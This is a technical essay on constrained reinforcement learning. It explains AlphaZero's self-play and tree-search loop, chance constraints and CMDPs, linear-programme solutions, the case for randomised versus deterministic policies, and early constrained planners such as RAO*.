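# Constrained reinforcement learning with self-play, tree search and neural networks

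## How AlphaZero learns, and what a constraint adds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping some other quantity, such as fuel burnt or the chance of a crash, at or below a threshold that the user sets at the start. Over the past decade, several groups have tried to build such constraints into agents modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. These agents look ahead by building a tree of possible futures, using a neural network to guide the search, and then train the network on the search results.

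AlphaZero maximises a single number. A user can train it to play as strongly as possible, but cannot also require that it fail in at most 1% of runs.

### The loop, step by step

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from only the rules and games against itself. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. The two programs differ in a few ways but use the same training loop.

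AlphaZero uses a neural network with a shared body and two output heads. For a position $s$, the network computes $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The policy head outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The value head outputs a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) on a tree whose nodes are positions and whose edges are moves. Each edge stores a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the policy head's probability for the move, a visit count $N(s,a)$, a total value $W(s,a)$ and a mean value $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$. Each simulation goes from the root, which is the current position, down to a leaf and back.

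On the way down the program selects, at every node, the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

This rule is PUCT. The bonus on the right is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate, so in the long run the choice depends mainly on $Q$. Suppose $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ and the moves at a node have 100 visits in total. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and a mean value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and a mean value of 0.05. A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, about 0.17, and B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The next simulation goes through B, even though A has the higher mean value so far.

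When the path reaches a leaf, the program expands it by adding an edge for every legal move, setting the counts to zero, and filling in the priors from the policy head. The same call to the network returns $v$. Older tree-search programs judged a new position by playing a quick game from there to the end, often with random moves, but AlphaGo Zero dropped those playouts.

In the backup step, the program goes back up the path and, for each edge, adds 1 to $N$, adds $v$ to $W$ (from the point of view of the player who moved) and recomputes $Q$. $Q$ is therefore an average over everything the search tried below that edge. Silver and colleagues argue in the chess and shogi paper that averaging suits neural networks because a network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree. The minimax rule used in classical chess engines instead carries the largest error up to the root.

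After 1,600 simulations in AlphaGo Zero, or 800 in AlphaZero's training, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The program divides each of these numbers by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\tau$ is a temperature. With visit counts of 60, 30 and 10, $\tau = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while $\tau = 0.5$ gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $\tau$ goes to 0, the probability of the most visited move goes to 1. AlphaGo Zero used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves of a training game, for variety, and then a temperature close to 0. AlphaZero chose moves in proportion to their visit counts during training and picked the most visited move in evaluation matches. Both programs also mixed random noise into the priors at the root so that the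 search would occasionally try moves to which the network gave a very low prior.

When the game ends, the rules give an outcome $z$, and the program stores a triple $(s, \pi, z)$ for every position along the way. Training then adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent on the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the value head's prediction towards the actual result. The second, a cross-entropy, moves the policy head's output towards the visit-count policy. The third keeps the weights small. The updated network then guides the next round of searches.

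In the Go paper, Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classical scheme that alternates between improving a policy and evaluating it. Search improves the policy, because $\pi$ usually picks much stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$, and the results of finished games are used to evaluate it. In their tournament, search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055, for the network alone playing its highest-probability move, to 5,185. A 200-point gap on this scale means the stronger player has a 75% chance of winning. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the final AlphaZero paper, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against Stockfish, the champion chess engine of 2016.

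### Self-play with and without an opponent

In a two-player game, self-play means the program chooses the moves for both sides. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the task gets harder as the learner improves. To ensure that the opponent kept improving, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always plays with the latest weights.

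Researchers often use the word "self-play" even for tasks without an opponent, such as a robot crossing a room. It then means only that the agent generates its own training data by searching, acting and recording what happens, and then trains on that data. The training loop stays almost the same, but the outcome $z$ becomes a sum of rewards whose scale depends on the task, and the task no longer gets harder as the agent improves. The next state often depends on chance instead of an opponent's move, so the same action can lead to different states. The search also still needs a way to simulate the results of actions. AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game, while its successor MuZero learns a model.

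### Where the recipe stands in 2026

*Minibal* (2026), a paper on balanced game-playing, calls the AlphaZero design "a dominant template" for superhuman play in many games of perfect information. Recent work mostly tries to reduce the computation it needs. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) puts the original training run for full-size Go at roughly 1.5 million hours on TPUs, Google's neural-network chips, which fits the 5,000 chips and 13 days that DeepMind reported. Training takes this much computation partly because every game starts from an empty board and may run past 250 moves, and several groups now start some games from chosen mid-game positions. This would need care under a limit on failures per run, because the failure rate from chosen positions is a poor guide to the rate from the real start.

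Using shallower searches also saves compute. But if a shallow search mostly repeats the network's initial preference, the policy head mostly trains on its own output. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that such a search yields many training positions but little new information about which moves are good.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) tested whether a learner can train without AlphaZero's tree search. At each position, the learner evaluates every position one move ahead and uses the best of those values as the training target. The researchers compared it with their own AlphaZero implementation on games small enough for a perfect solver to grade the results, and gave both learners the same number of training positions and gradient updates. The search-free learner estimated values more accurately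 than AlphaZero did at every search budget from 32 to 512 simulations, and none of its 20 training runs per game diverged. In direct matches against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move, scored from −1 to 1, it scored −0.09 on Connect Four and +0.38 on 7×7 Hex. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move on Connect Four and 49 on Hex.

On Othello and 9×9 Go, however, the one-step player remained weaker than MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero implementation searching with 200 simulations. But MiniZero got stronger when Boige and colleagues used their learned values in its search. They suggest that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning good values, though they do not conclude that it is unnecessary. They have not tried full-size Go or chess.

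This may not carry over to constrained problems, where a failure probability is one more value to learn. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that their training is stable because the players alternate. An overestimate for one side becomes an underestimate for the other a move earlier, so errors may partly cancel. A single agent doesn't have this alternation. If it keeps picking the action with the lowest estimated risk, it will tend to pick actions whose risk its network has underestimated, which could lead it to violate the constraint.

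### Writing a limit down

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, either deterministic (it always chooses the same action in the same state) or stochastic (it draws the action from a distribution). The agent aims to maximise the expected return $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$.

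Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds observations $o$ that arrive with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ after the agent takes action $a$ and the world moves to $s'$. Go is a mild case. Its rules forbid repeating a position, so the stones on the board do not fully determine which moves are legal, and AlphaGo Zero's network therefore takes the last eight board positions as input. When a short history is not enough, the agent can keep a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden state, and update it after each step by Bayes' rule:

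$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. A planner can treat it as the state and search over beliefs much as AlphaZero searches over positions.

A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a cost $C(s,a)$ and a threshold $\Delta$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_C^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \Delta.$$

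The cost has its own discount factor $\gamma_C$, which may be 1. A chance constraint looks like a different sort of object. It names a set of failure states $F$ and limits the probability that a run ever enters it:

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } s_t \in F) \le \Delta.$$

A chance constraint is a special case of an expected-cost constraint. If failure is absorbing, so that a run that enters $F$ never leaves, we can assign a cost of 1 to the step that enters $F$ and 0 to every other step, and set $\gamma_C = 1$. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. In the CMDP's notation, $C(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in F} T(s' \mid s,a)$ when $s$ is outside $F$, and $C(s,a) = 0$ when $s$ is in $F$. When the state is hidden, the agent averages $C(s,a)$ over its belief.

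Both conditions are necessary. If a run could leave $F$ and come back, the total would count every entry into failure, and its expectation could exceed the probability of failing. Discounting the cost is the more dangerous mistake because it understates the probability of failure. With $\gamma_C = 0.99$, a policy that fails in every run, but only at step 460, has an expected cost of $0.99^{460}$, just under 0.01, and would pass a 1% limit.

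The conversion also works in only one direction. An expected cost of 1 could mean a cost of 1 in every run or a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred, and a CMDP's constraint doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Where the loop has no place for a limit

In chess, a value of $v = 0$ fits both a position that is a certain draw and one that the program will win half the time and lose half the time. A user who accepts losses in at most 10% of games needs to tell these apart, which is impossible from the average alone. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem only because Go, as it played the game, has no draws, so the probability of winning determines the probability of losing. Later implementations still output a single value. For example, the documentation of OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a version in an open-source library of games and algorithms, lists exactly two network outputs, a value and a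 policy.

It is easy to add a third head that estimates the failure probability, but nothing else in the loop would use it. PUCT ranks actions by $Q$ plus a bonus, so the search favours high-value actions regardless of risk, and the program then chooses its move from the resulting visit counts. The original loop strictly excludes only illegal moves, by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. Legality depends only on the position, whereas whether a 1% limit permits a risky move depends on how much risk the rest of the plan will add and how much of the limit earlier moves have already used up.

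If the search gives most of its visits to a reckless move, the cross-entropy term raises the policy head's probability for that move during training. The next search then starts with a larger prior on the move and is likely to visit it more. Training games also include random noise and sampled moves, so a failure head trained on them would estimate how often the exploring agent fails. That rate can differ considerably from the failure rate of the greedy agent that the user deploys.

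### Why a fixed penalty does not set a failure rate

The obvious fix is to keep the training loop unchanged and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a run fails. AlphaZero can then still maximise a single number, the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the failure probability. Suppose an agent has three plans to choose from and the user wants at most 1% of runs to fail.

| Plan | Expected reward | Failure probability | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 1,000 |
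|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 9 | 0 | −90 |
| B | 8 | 1% | 7.9 | 7 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Plan B is the right answer, and any penalty $\lambda$ between about 22 and 300 selects it. But calculating that range requires the values in the table, which the agent has yet to learn. If plan A's reward rises from 10 to 20 and nothing else changes, then at $\lambda = 100$ plan A scores 10 against 7 for plan B, and the failure rate jumps from 1% to 10%. A constraint on the failure rate would have kept plan B. A fixed penalty determines how much each failure lowers the score, but it doesn't fix the failure rate, which can also drift during training as the network discovers better plans.

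In practice the user trains, measures the failure rate, adjusts $\lambda$ and trains again. DeepMind faced a smaller version of this problem in 2017. AlphaGo Zero resigned games it judged lost to save computing time, and Silver and colleagues wanted fewer than 5% of those games to be ones it could still have won. No fixed resignation value guarantees such a rate, so they played 10% of games to the end with resignation switched off and set the value from the errors they measured. This approach is easy when one number controls one decision and mistakes are harmless, but much less attractive when each measurement takes a full training run and each error is a crash.

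Large penalties also fit badly into AlphaZero's network, because its value head outputs numbers between −1 and 1. To fit a penalty of 100 into that range, a designer must shrink all returns about a hundredfold, which reduces the difference in reward between plans A and B from 2 to 0.02. The network's estimation error can easily exceed that difference.

Even with a perfectly tuned $\lambda$, the agent can miss the limit. If the user allows failure in 5% of runs, no value of $\lambda$ leads to a plan with that failure rate, because the choice switches from plan A, which fails in 10% of runs, to plan B, which fails in 1%. To fail in exactly 5% of runs and collect more reward than B alone, the agent would have to choose randomly between A and B.

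## When a constrained policy has to randomise

When the probability of failure is limited, choosing at random can double an agent's expected reward, even if the agent makes only one decision. Suppose it chooses once between two actions. The risky action gives an average reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.04. The safe action gives a reward of 2 and never fails. The probability of failure must not exceed the threshold Δ = 0.01. The risky action fails four times as often as Δ allows, so a deterministic policy has to choose the safe action and gets a reward of 2. A stochastic policy can choose the risky action with probability 0.25. It then fails with probability 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, exactly the limit, and its expected reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.

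An unconstrained MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal deterministic policy, so randomising is never necessary. Mathematicians worked out how a constraint changes this well before anyone combined tree search with neural networks.

### A linear programme over state-action frequencies

The standard method appears in Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and theoretical work such as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) still starts from it. The idea is to stop treating the policy as the unknown. The unknowns are instead the frequencies $x(s,a)$, the expected number of times that a run visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Assume that every run ends, so that nothing needs a discount, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a run starts in $s$. The problem becomes

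$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} C(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le \Delta,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \sum_{s',a'} T(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in which the run continues}.$$

Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, compare the last line to water in a network of pipes. One unit of flow enters at the start, actions carry it from state to state, and whatever flows into a state has to flow out. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of the flows. The problem is therefore linear, so standard solvers can find the optimum in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

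The policy then comes from a division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches $s$, so the choice of action there does not matter. The two-action example has one state, and the programme is to maximise $10x_{\text{risky}} + 2x_{\text{safe}}$ subject to $x_{\text{risky}} + x_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and $0.04\,x_{\text{risky}} \le 0.01$. The solution is $x_{\text{risky}} = 0.25$.

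This policy looks only at the current state, but a policy that uses the history can't do better. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a short proof for the discounted case. The division above turns the frequencies of any policy, however much history it uses, into a memoryless policy. The frequencies of both policies satisfy the same flow equations, which have only one solution for a given memoryless policy. The two policies therefore have the same frequencies, and so the same expected reward and expected cost.

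The linear programme needs reward and cost to share one set of frequencies. A limit on failure probability requires an undiscounted cost, so a discounted reward would need different frequencies. Eugene Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best memoryless policy with mixed discount factors is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If runs have bounded length, the designer can avoid this difficulty by adding the step number $t$ to the state and multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Both totals are then undiscounted.

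The programme's size is the more serious obstacle. It has a variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot be written down for a problem as large as Go. Schmalz and Trevizan describe a partial remedy called i2-dual, which starts with the initial state, solves the programme for the states included so far, and then adds only the new states that the current best policy would reach. Heuristics estimate the costs of continuing beyond the included states.

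### One extra action per constraint

The linear programme also shows how much randomising a policy needs. If a linear programme has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting $x \ge 0$. This programme has one flow equation per state and $K$ cost limits. Every state that the policy reaches needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most $K$ for additional actions. With a single limit, some optimal policy therefore mixes two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else.

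*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proved a version of this for long-run average rewards and costs, where an agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) gives a corresponding bound for discounted problems, but notes that the agent may return to the same state and randomise again, possibly without end. If the policy may change over time, the number of constraints can limit how many times the agent randomises in any single run.

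The agent can also toss the coin once, before the run starts, and then follow whichever deterministic policy it selects. In a finite problem, the achievable pairs of cost and reward are exactly the weighted averages of the pairs that deterministic policies achieve. For the two actions, these pairs form the line segment from (0, 2) to (0.04, 10), which meets the cost limit at (0.01, 4). Threshold UCT, a 2024 search algorithm, directly tracks the upper edge of such a set, called the Pareto curve.

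Every linear programme has a dual, whose variables measure how much the optimum changes as each constraint is relaxed. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the dual for CMDPs. In the two-action example, it is to minimise $W + 0.01\lambda$ subject to $W \ge 10 - 0.04\lambda$, $W \ge 2$ and $\lambda \ge 0$, where $W$ is the value of the start state after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of risk. The minimum is at $\lambda = 200$ and $W = 2$, for a total of 4, the same as before. Raising Δ from 0.01 to 0.02 would add 200 × 0.01 = 2 to this total, because the agent could then play the risky action half the time and earn 6.

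The dual also explains why even a perfectly tuned penalty can miss a limit. At $\lambda = 200$ the risky action scores 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2, the same as the safe one, so every mixture of the two also scores 2. The slightest change in $\lambda$ makes one action better, and the agent then always chooses it. The blog post makes the general point that, with the correct multiplier, the constrained optimum is one of the best policies for the penalised reward, but there are usually infinitely many others, some of which break the limit. A learner that raised $\lambda$ after too many failures and lowered it after too few would keep switching between the two actions as $\lambda$ moved around 200. Its average behaviour over training might come close to the right mixture, but if training stopped on a deterministic policy, that policy would fail in either 4% of runs or none.

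The right mixture also depends on where runs start. Suppose half of all runs start in a state with no risky option. In the other half, the agent can now play the risky action half the time, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 is again 1%. The blog post gives a two-state example in which no single memoryless policy is optimal for every starting distribution, whereas without constraints such a policy always exists.

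This is a problem for a program that runs a new search before every move. If an agent faces the two-action choice twice in one run and solves it with Δ = 0.01 each time, it fails in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of runs, nearly twice the limit. The second search needs the remaining threshold as an input.

### Why deterministic policies are harder to compute

Requiring a deterministic policy adds to the linear programme the condition that each state has at most one non-zero $x(s,a)$. This condition removes the convexity that makes linear programmes easy to solve, since the average of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic.

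Suppose a vehicle passes three possible detours and has 10 units of fuel for them. Detour A gives a reward of 10 and burns 6 units, B gives 8 and burns 5, and C gives 7 and burns 5. If the limit applies only to expected fuel, the vehicle can choose detours in order of reward per unit of fuel, taking A always and B four times out of five. Its average reward is then 16.4 and its average fuel use is 10 units. It randomises at only one detour, consistent with the bound. The best deterministic plan takes B and C for a reward of 15, and leaves out A even though A gives the most reward per unit of fuel. The planner can't tell this from A's reward and fuel use alone. It has to compare combinations of detours, and each further detour doubles the number of combinations. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

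Feinberg's proof uses a different classic problem, that of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a tour of a graph that visits every node once and returns to the start. In the blog post's simple version, the states are the nodes, the actions are the edges, $\gamma$ is 1/2, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the start node. A deterministic policy that returns to the start every $m$ steps has a value of $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. With five nodes, a full tour has a value of 32/31 and a three-step loop has a value of 8/7. Two constraints then force the value to be exactly 32/31. A deterministic policy can satisfy them only by making the full tour, so even deciding whether an acceptable deterministic policy exists is as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle. If the graph allows it, a stochastic policy can reach 32/31 without a full tour by mixing a shorter loop with a path that never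 returns to the start.

With one expected-cost limit, it is easy to find out whether any deterministic policy is acceptable. The planner ignores the reward, minimises the expected cost, and checks the minimum against Δ. Only finding the acceptable policy with the highest reward is hard. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that under a single chance constraint even finding an acceptable policy is NP-hard. That constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget, so the planner has to keep track of every total the run might have reached. This difficulty doesn't arise when the limit is on entering failure states, because the state already shows whether the run has failed and the constraint is an expected-cost limit.

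Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, found the best deterministic policy with a mixed-integer programme, that is, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. As Schmalz and Trevizan present it, each state-action pair gets a switch $z(s,a)$ that is either 0 or 1, with

$$\sum_a z(s,a) \le 1, \qquad x(s,a) \le M\,z(s,a).$$

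Flow can pass only through an action whose switch is on, and each state has at most one such action. The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any frequency in the solution. If it is too small, the solver may discard the best policy or wrongly report that there is none. If it is far too large, rounding errors let a little flow through switches that are off, so the policy is no longer deterministic. Discounting keeps the frequencies bounded. Without it, a run can repeat a loop many times before it ends, and the general bound that Schmalz and Trevizan prove is $p_{\min}^{-n}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ is the number of non-goal states. With $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and 20 such states, the bound is $10^{20}$. They also give tighter bounds for special cases and a way to avoid $M$ using a feature of commercial solvers that allows only one non-zero variable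 in a group.

Since exact solutions are hard, McMahan looked for approximate ones. The 2024 algorithm handles one constraint, which can limit expected cost or have to hold in every run. The resulting policy satisfies the constraint exactly and earns a reward within ε of the best deterministic policy's. The algorithm swaps the roles of reward and cost, looking for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least $v$. The demand $v$ becomes part of the state, and with each action the planner chooses a demand for every possible next state, so that their average equals the reward still required. Rounding the demands to a grid keeps their number manageable. The running time is at most proportional to $H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$ for $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of size up to $r_{\max}$. This bound is polynomial, but it grows ten million times larger when runs are ten times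 longer, so I don't expect anyone to use the algorithm on a large problem.

A later paper extends the approach to budget-type chance constraints and to several constraints at once. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives up exact compliance instead of reward: the policy earns at least as much as the best one that obeys the limits, but may exceed each limit by ε. Unless P = NP, some such slack is unavoidable in polynomial time. Here the planner carries the remaining threshold $b$ in the state and divides it among the possible next states so that

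$$C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b_{s'} \le b.$$

Suppose 0.01 of the allowed failure probability is left and a harmless action leads to one of two equally likely states. The planner can allow a failure probability of 0.01 in both, or 0.02 in one and 0 in the other. It will choose the uneven split if taking the risk increases expected reward more in one state than in the other.

### When chance events can serve as the coin

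An uneven split can help even if the two states offer the same prospects. Suppose the agent sees a die roll, which has no effect on rewards or failures, before it chooses between the risky and the safe action. A deterministic policy can play the risky action on a six and the safe one otherwise. It fails in 0.67% of runs and earns about 3.33, two thirds of the way from 2 to 4. With two distinguishable dice, the policy can play the risky action on 9 of the 36 outcomes and match the stochastic policy exactly.

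Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, studied atomless MDPs, in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. A typical example is an MDP whose state is a position measured on a continuous scale. They proved that in a discounted atomless MDP with bounded rewards, every policy has a deterministic, memoryless counterpart with the same expected total on every criterion, so randomising gains nothing under any number of expected-cost limits. They extended this result to undiscounted problems whose runs end soon enough under every policy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, gave new proofs for more general state spaces.

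The condition on the start matters because an agent can't base a decision on a random event that hasn't happened yet. In the original two-action problem, every run starts in the same state and the agent decides at once, so the gap remains. Chess has a fixed starting position and no chance events. A robot with a noisy camera observes plenty of randomness, but a planner that keeps only a belief about the hidden state discards much of it. An observation unrelated to the hidden state leaves the belief unchanged, so a deterministic rule based on beliefs can't respond to it.

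Randomising also gains nothing when the limit has to hold in every run. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied limits that the accumulated cost may never exceed. If a stochastic policy obeys such a limit, every action it might draw is acceptable, so the agent can always take the one with the highest value. The resulting deterministic policy also obeys the limit, and its expected reward is at least as high. Randomising can therefore help in an ordinary CMDP only because the limit there applies to an average. The deterministic policy has to remember the cost so far, and finding the best one is still NP-hard, again because of the knapsack problem.

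### Whether to randomise

When the constraint limits an average, the main reason to randomise is to earn more reward. The two-action policy earns twice as much, and the blog post's example shows that requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the reward by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. Stochastic policies are also easier to compute. The linear programme is useful even to someone who wants a deterministic policy, because its optimum is an upper bound on what any deterministic policy can earn. In the fuel example, the bound is 16.4, so the plan worth 15 is at most 1.4 below the best deterministic policy.

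Schmalz and Trevizan, however, list settings where people want or need deterministic policies. Agents that act together find it hard to coordinate if each one randomises, random medical treatment decisions raise ethical problems, and aviation rules may forbid randomised policies. I find their example of a traveller more persuasive than the list. The traveller wants the cheapest trip that uses, on average, at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time.

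| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The optimal policy goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average, it has a cost of 2.6, uses 4.2 units of fuel and takes exactly 5 units of time. But every trip breaks a limit, because slow trips take too long and fast trips use too much fuel. Many people would rather go at medium speed, at a cost of 7.

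This is an objection to limits on averages. A traveller who has to arrive on time on every trip needs a constraint that requires it, and randomising has no advantage under that constraint. A limit on failure probability is different, because a single run either fails or doesn't, and a rate of 1% is only meaningful over many runs. Over 10,000 runs, the quarter mixture produces about 100 failures, as many as a deterministic policy with a failure probability of 1%. But all 100 come from the roughly 2,500 runs in which the draw picked the risky action. Anyone affected by one of those runs faced a 4% risk, and after a crash the operator would have to explain that the agent took an action with four times the permitted risk because of a random number.

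A deterministic policy can't start with an action that would break the limit if taken in every run, because it takes the same first action every time. It can take such an action later, in a state that only some runs reach. For example, if a chance event with probability 1/2 leads to a state, the policy can take an action there that fails 2% of the time and still satisfy a 1% limit, with the randomness coming from the chance event rather than the policy.

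Deterministic policies are also easier to audit because a tester can run one once in a given state and see what it does. Checking that a stochastic policy takes a risk 25% of the time, and not 35%, requires many trials. Recording the random seed makes a stochastic run repeatable. The blog post acknowledges this but argues that accountability and explainability remain a problem, and I think that is right. The same problem applies to a deterministic policy that takes a risk because of the last digit of a sensor reading, since an auditor could replay the decision exactly and still find no good reason for it.

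Errors in the estimates are a weaker argument for a deterministic policy than they may appear. The optimal mixture uses the whole threshold, so if the risky action really fails 5% of the time, the agent fails in 1.25% of runs. Always playing safe avoids this. However, a deterministic policy that uses the whole threshold is just as vulnerable to estimation errors, and the remedy for both is to plan with a smaller Δ. I would use the mixture for many interchangeable runs where the operator cares about the overall failure rate. If somebody has to justify each run separately, the deterministic policy is probably worth the lost reward.

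### AlphaZero's randomness is a different thing

AlphaZero randomises through sampled training moves and root noise, but neither is tied to Δ, so neither is designed to produce the mixture that a constraint requires. Suppose a search of 800 simulations gives 600 visits to the risky action and 200 to the safe one. Sampling with a temperature of 1 plays the risky action in 75% of runs and fails in 3%. A temperature near 0 always plays it and fails in 4%. With a temperature of 1, searching for longer raises the failure rate, because PUCT gives a growing share of its visits to the action with the higher value, which here is the risky one. The constrained optimum is still to play the risky action in 25% of runs, even for an agent that knows every probability exactly.

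AlphaZero can drop its randomness after training, but a constrained agent has to keep its mixture. If Δ were 0.024, the best policy would play the risky action 60% of the time. An agent that switched to its most probable action for deployment would then fail in 4% of runs, above the 2.4% limit. Changing the temperature also alters the mixture. At $\tau = 0.5$, a mixture of 25% risky and 75% safe becomes 10% and 90%, and the expected reward falls from 4 to 2.8. The agent has to calculate the right mixture from the threshold and its estimates of reward and risk. RAlph, an AlphaZero-style learner from 2020, does this by solving a linear programme inside its search tree.

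## The first tree searches with constraints, 2016–2018

Before anyone combined a constraint with a learned network, four planners used constraints in plain tree search. RAO* (2016) and Vulcan (2018) return deterministic policies, so in the two-action example they would always choose the safe action and earn 2. CC-POMCP and RAMCP, both from 2018, return stochastic policies and can reach the optimum of 4. All four need a model or simulator of the task, and because they learn nothing from one run to the next, they have to search afresh for every new problem.

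### Cutting off risky branches

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) presented RAO* in a paper of the same name. It plans over beliefs, for a fixed number of steps, under a chance constraint. At each belief it tracks the execution risk, which is the probability that the run will still enter a failure state. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, give the version for a visible state. If $r(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ fails immediately, the execution risk is

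$$er(s) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} T(s' \mid s,a)\,er(s'),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes in $s$. The planner doesn't know $er(s')$ for states it has not explored yet, so RAO* substitutes a heuristic that never overestimates it. If an action breaks the limit even on this optimistic estimate, no acceptable policy can include it, and RAO* prunes the branch. Take a limit of 0.01 and an action that fails immediately with probability 0.004 and otherwise leads to one of two equally likely states. If the heuristic gives these states risks of 0 and 0.02, the total is 0.004 + 0.498 × 0.02, or about 0.014, and the action can go.

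RAO* uses a second heuristic, which never underestimates the reward, to choose where to search next. It repeatedly computes the best policy for the part of the problem explored so far, then explores further along that policy, until it finds the optimal deterministic policy. Santana and colleagues tried it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents.

The optimism that makes the pruning safe can also make RAO* underestimate risk if the search has to stop early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. If RAO* stops before exploring one particular state, it estimates its current policy's risk at 1/4, when the real risk is 3/4. Ayton and Williams note that RAO* may also have to recompute its policy every time it adds states, which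 in the worst case means going through every possible policy.

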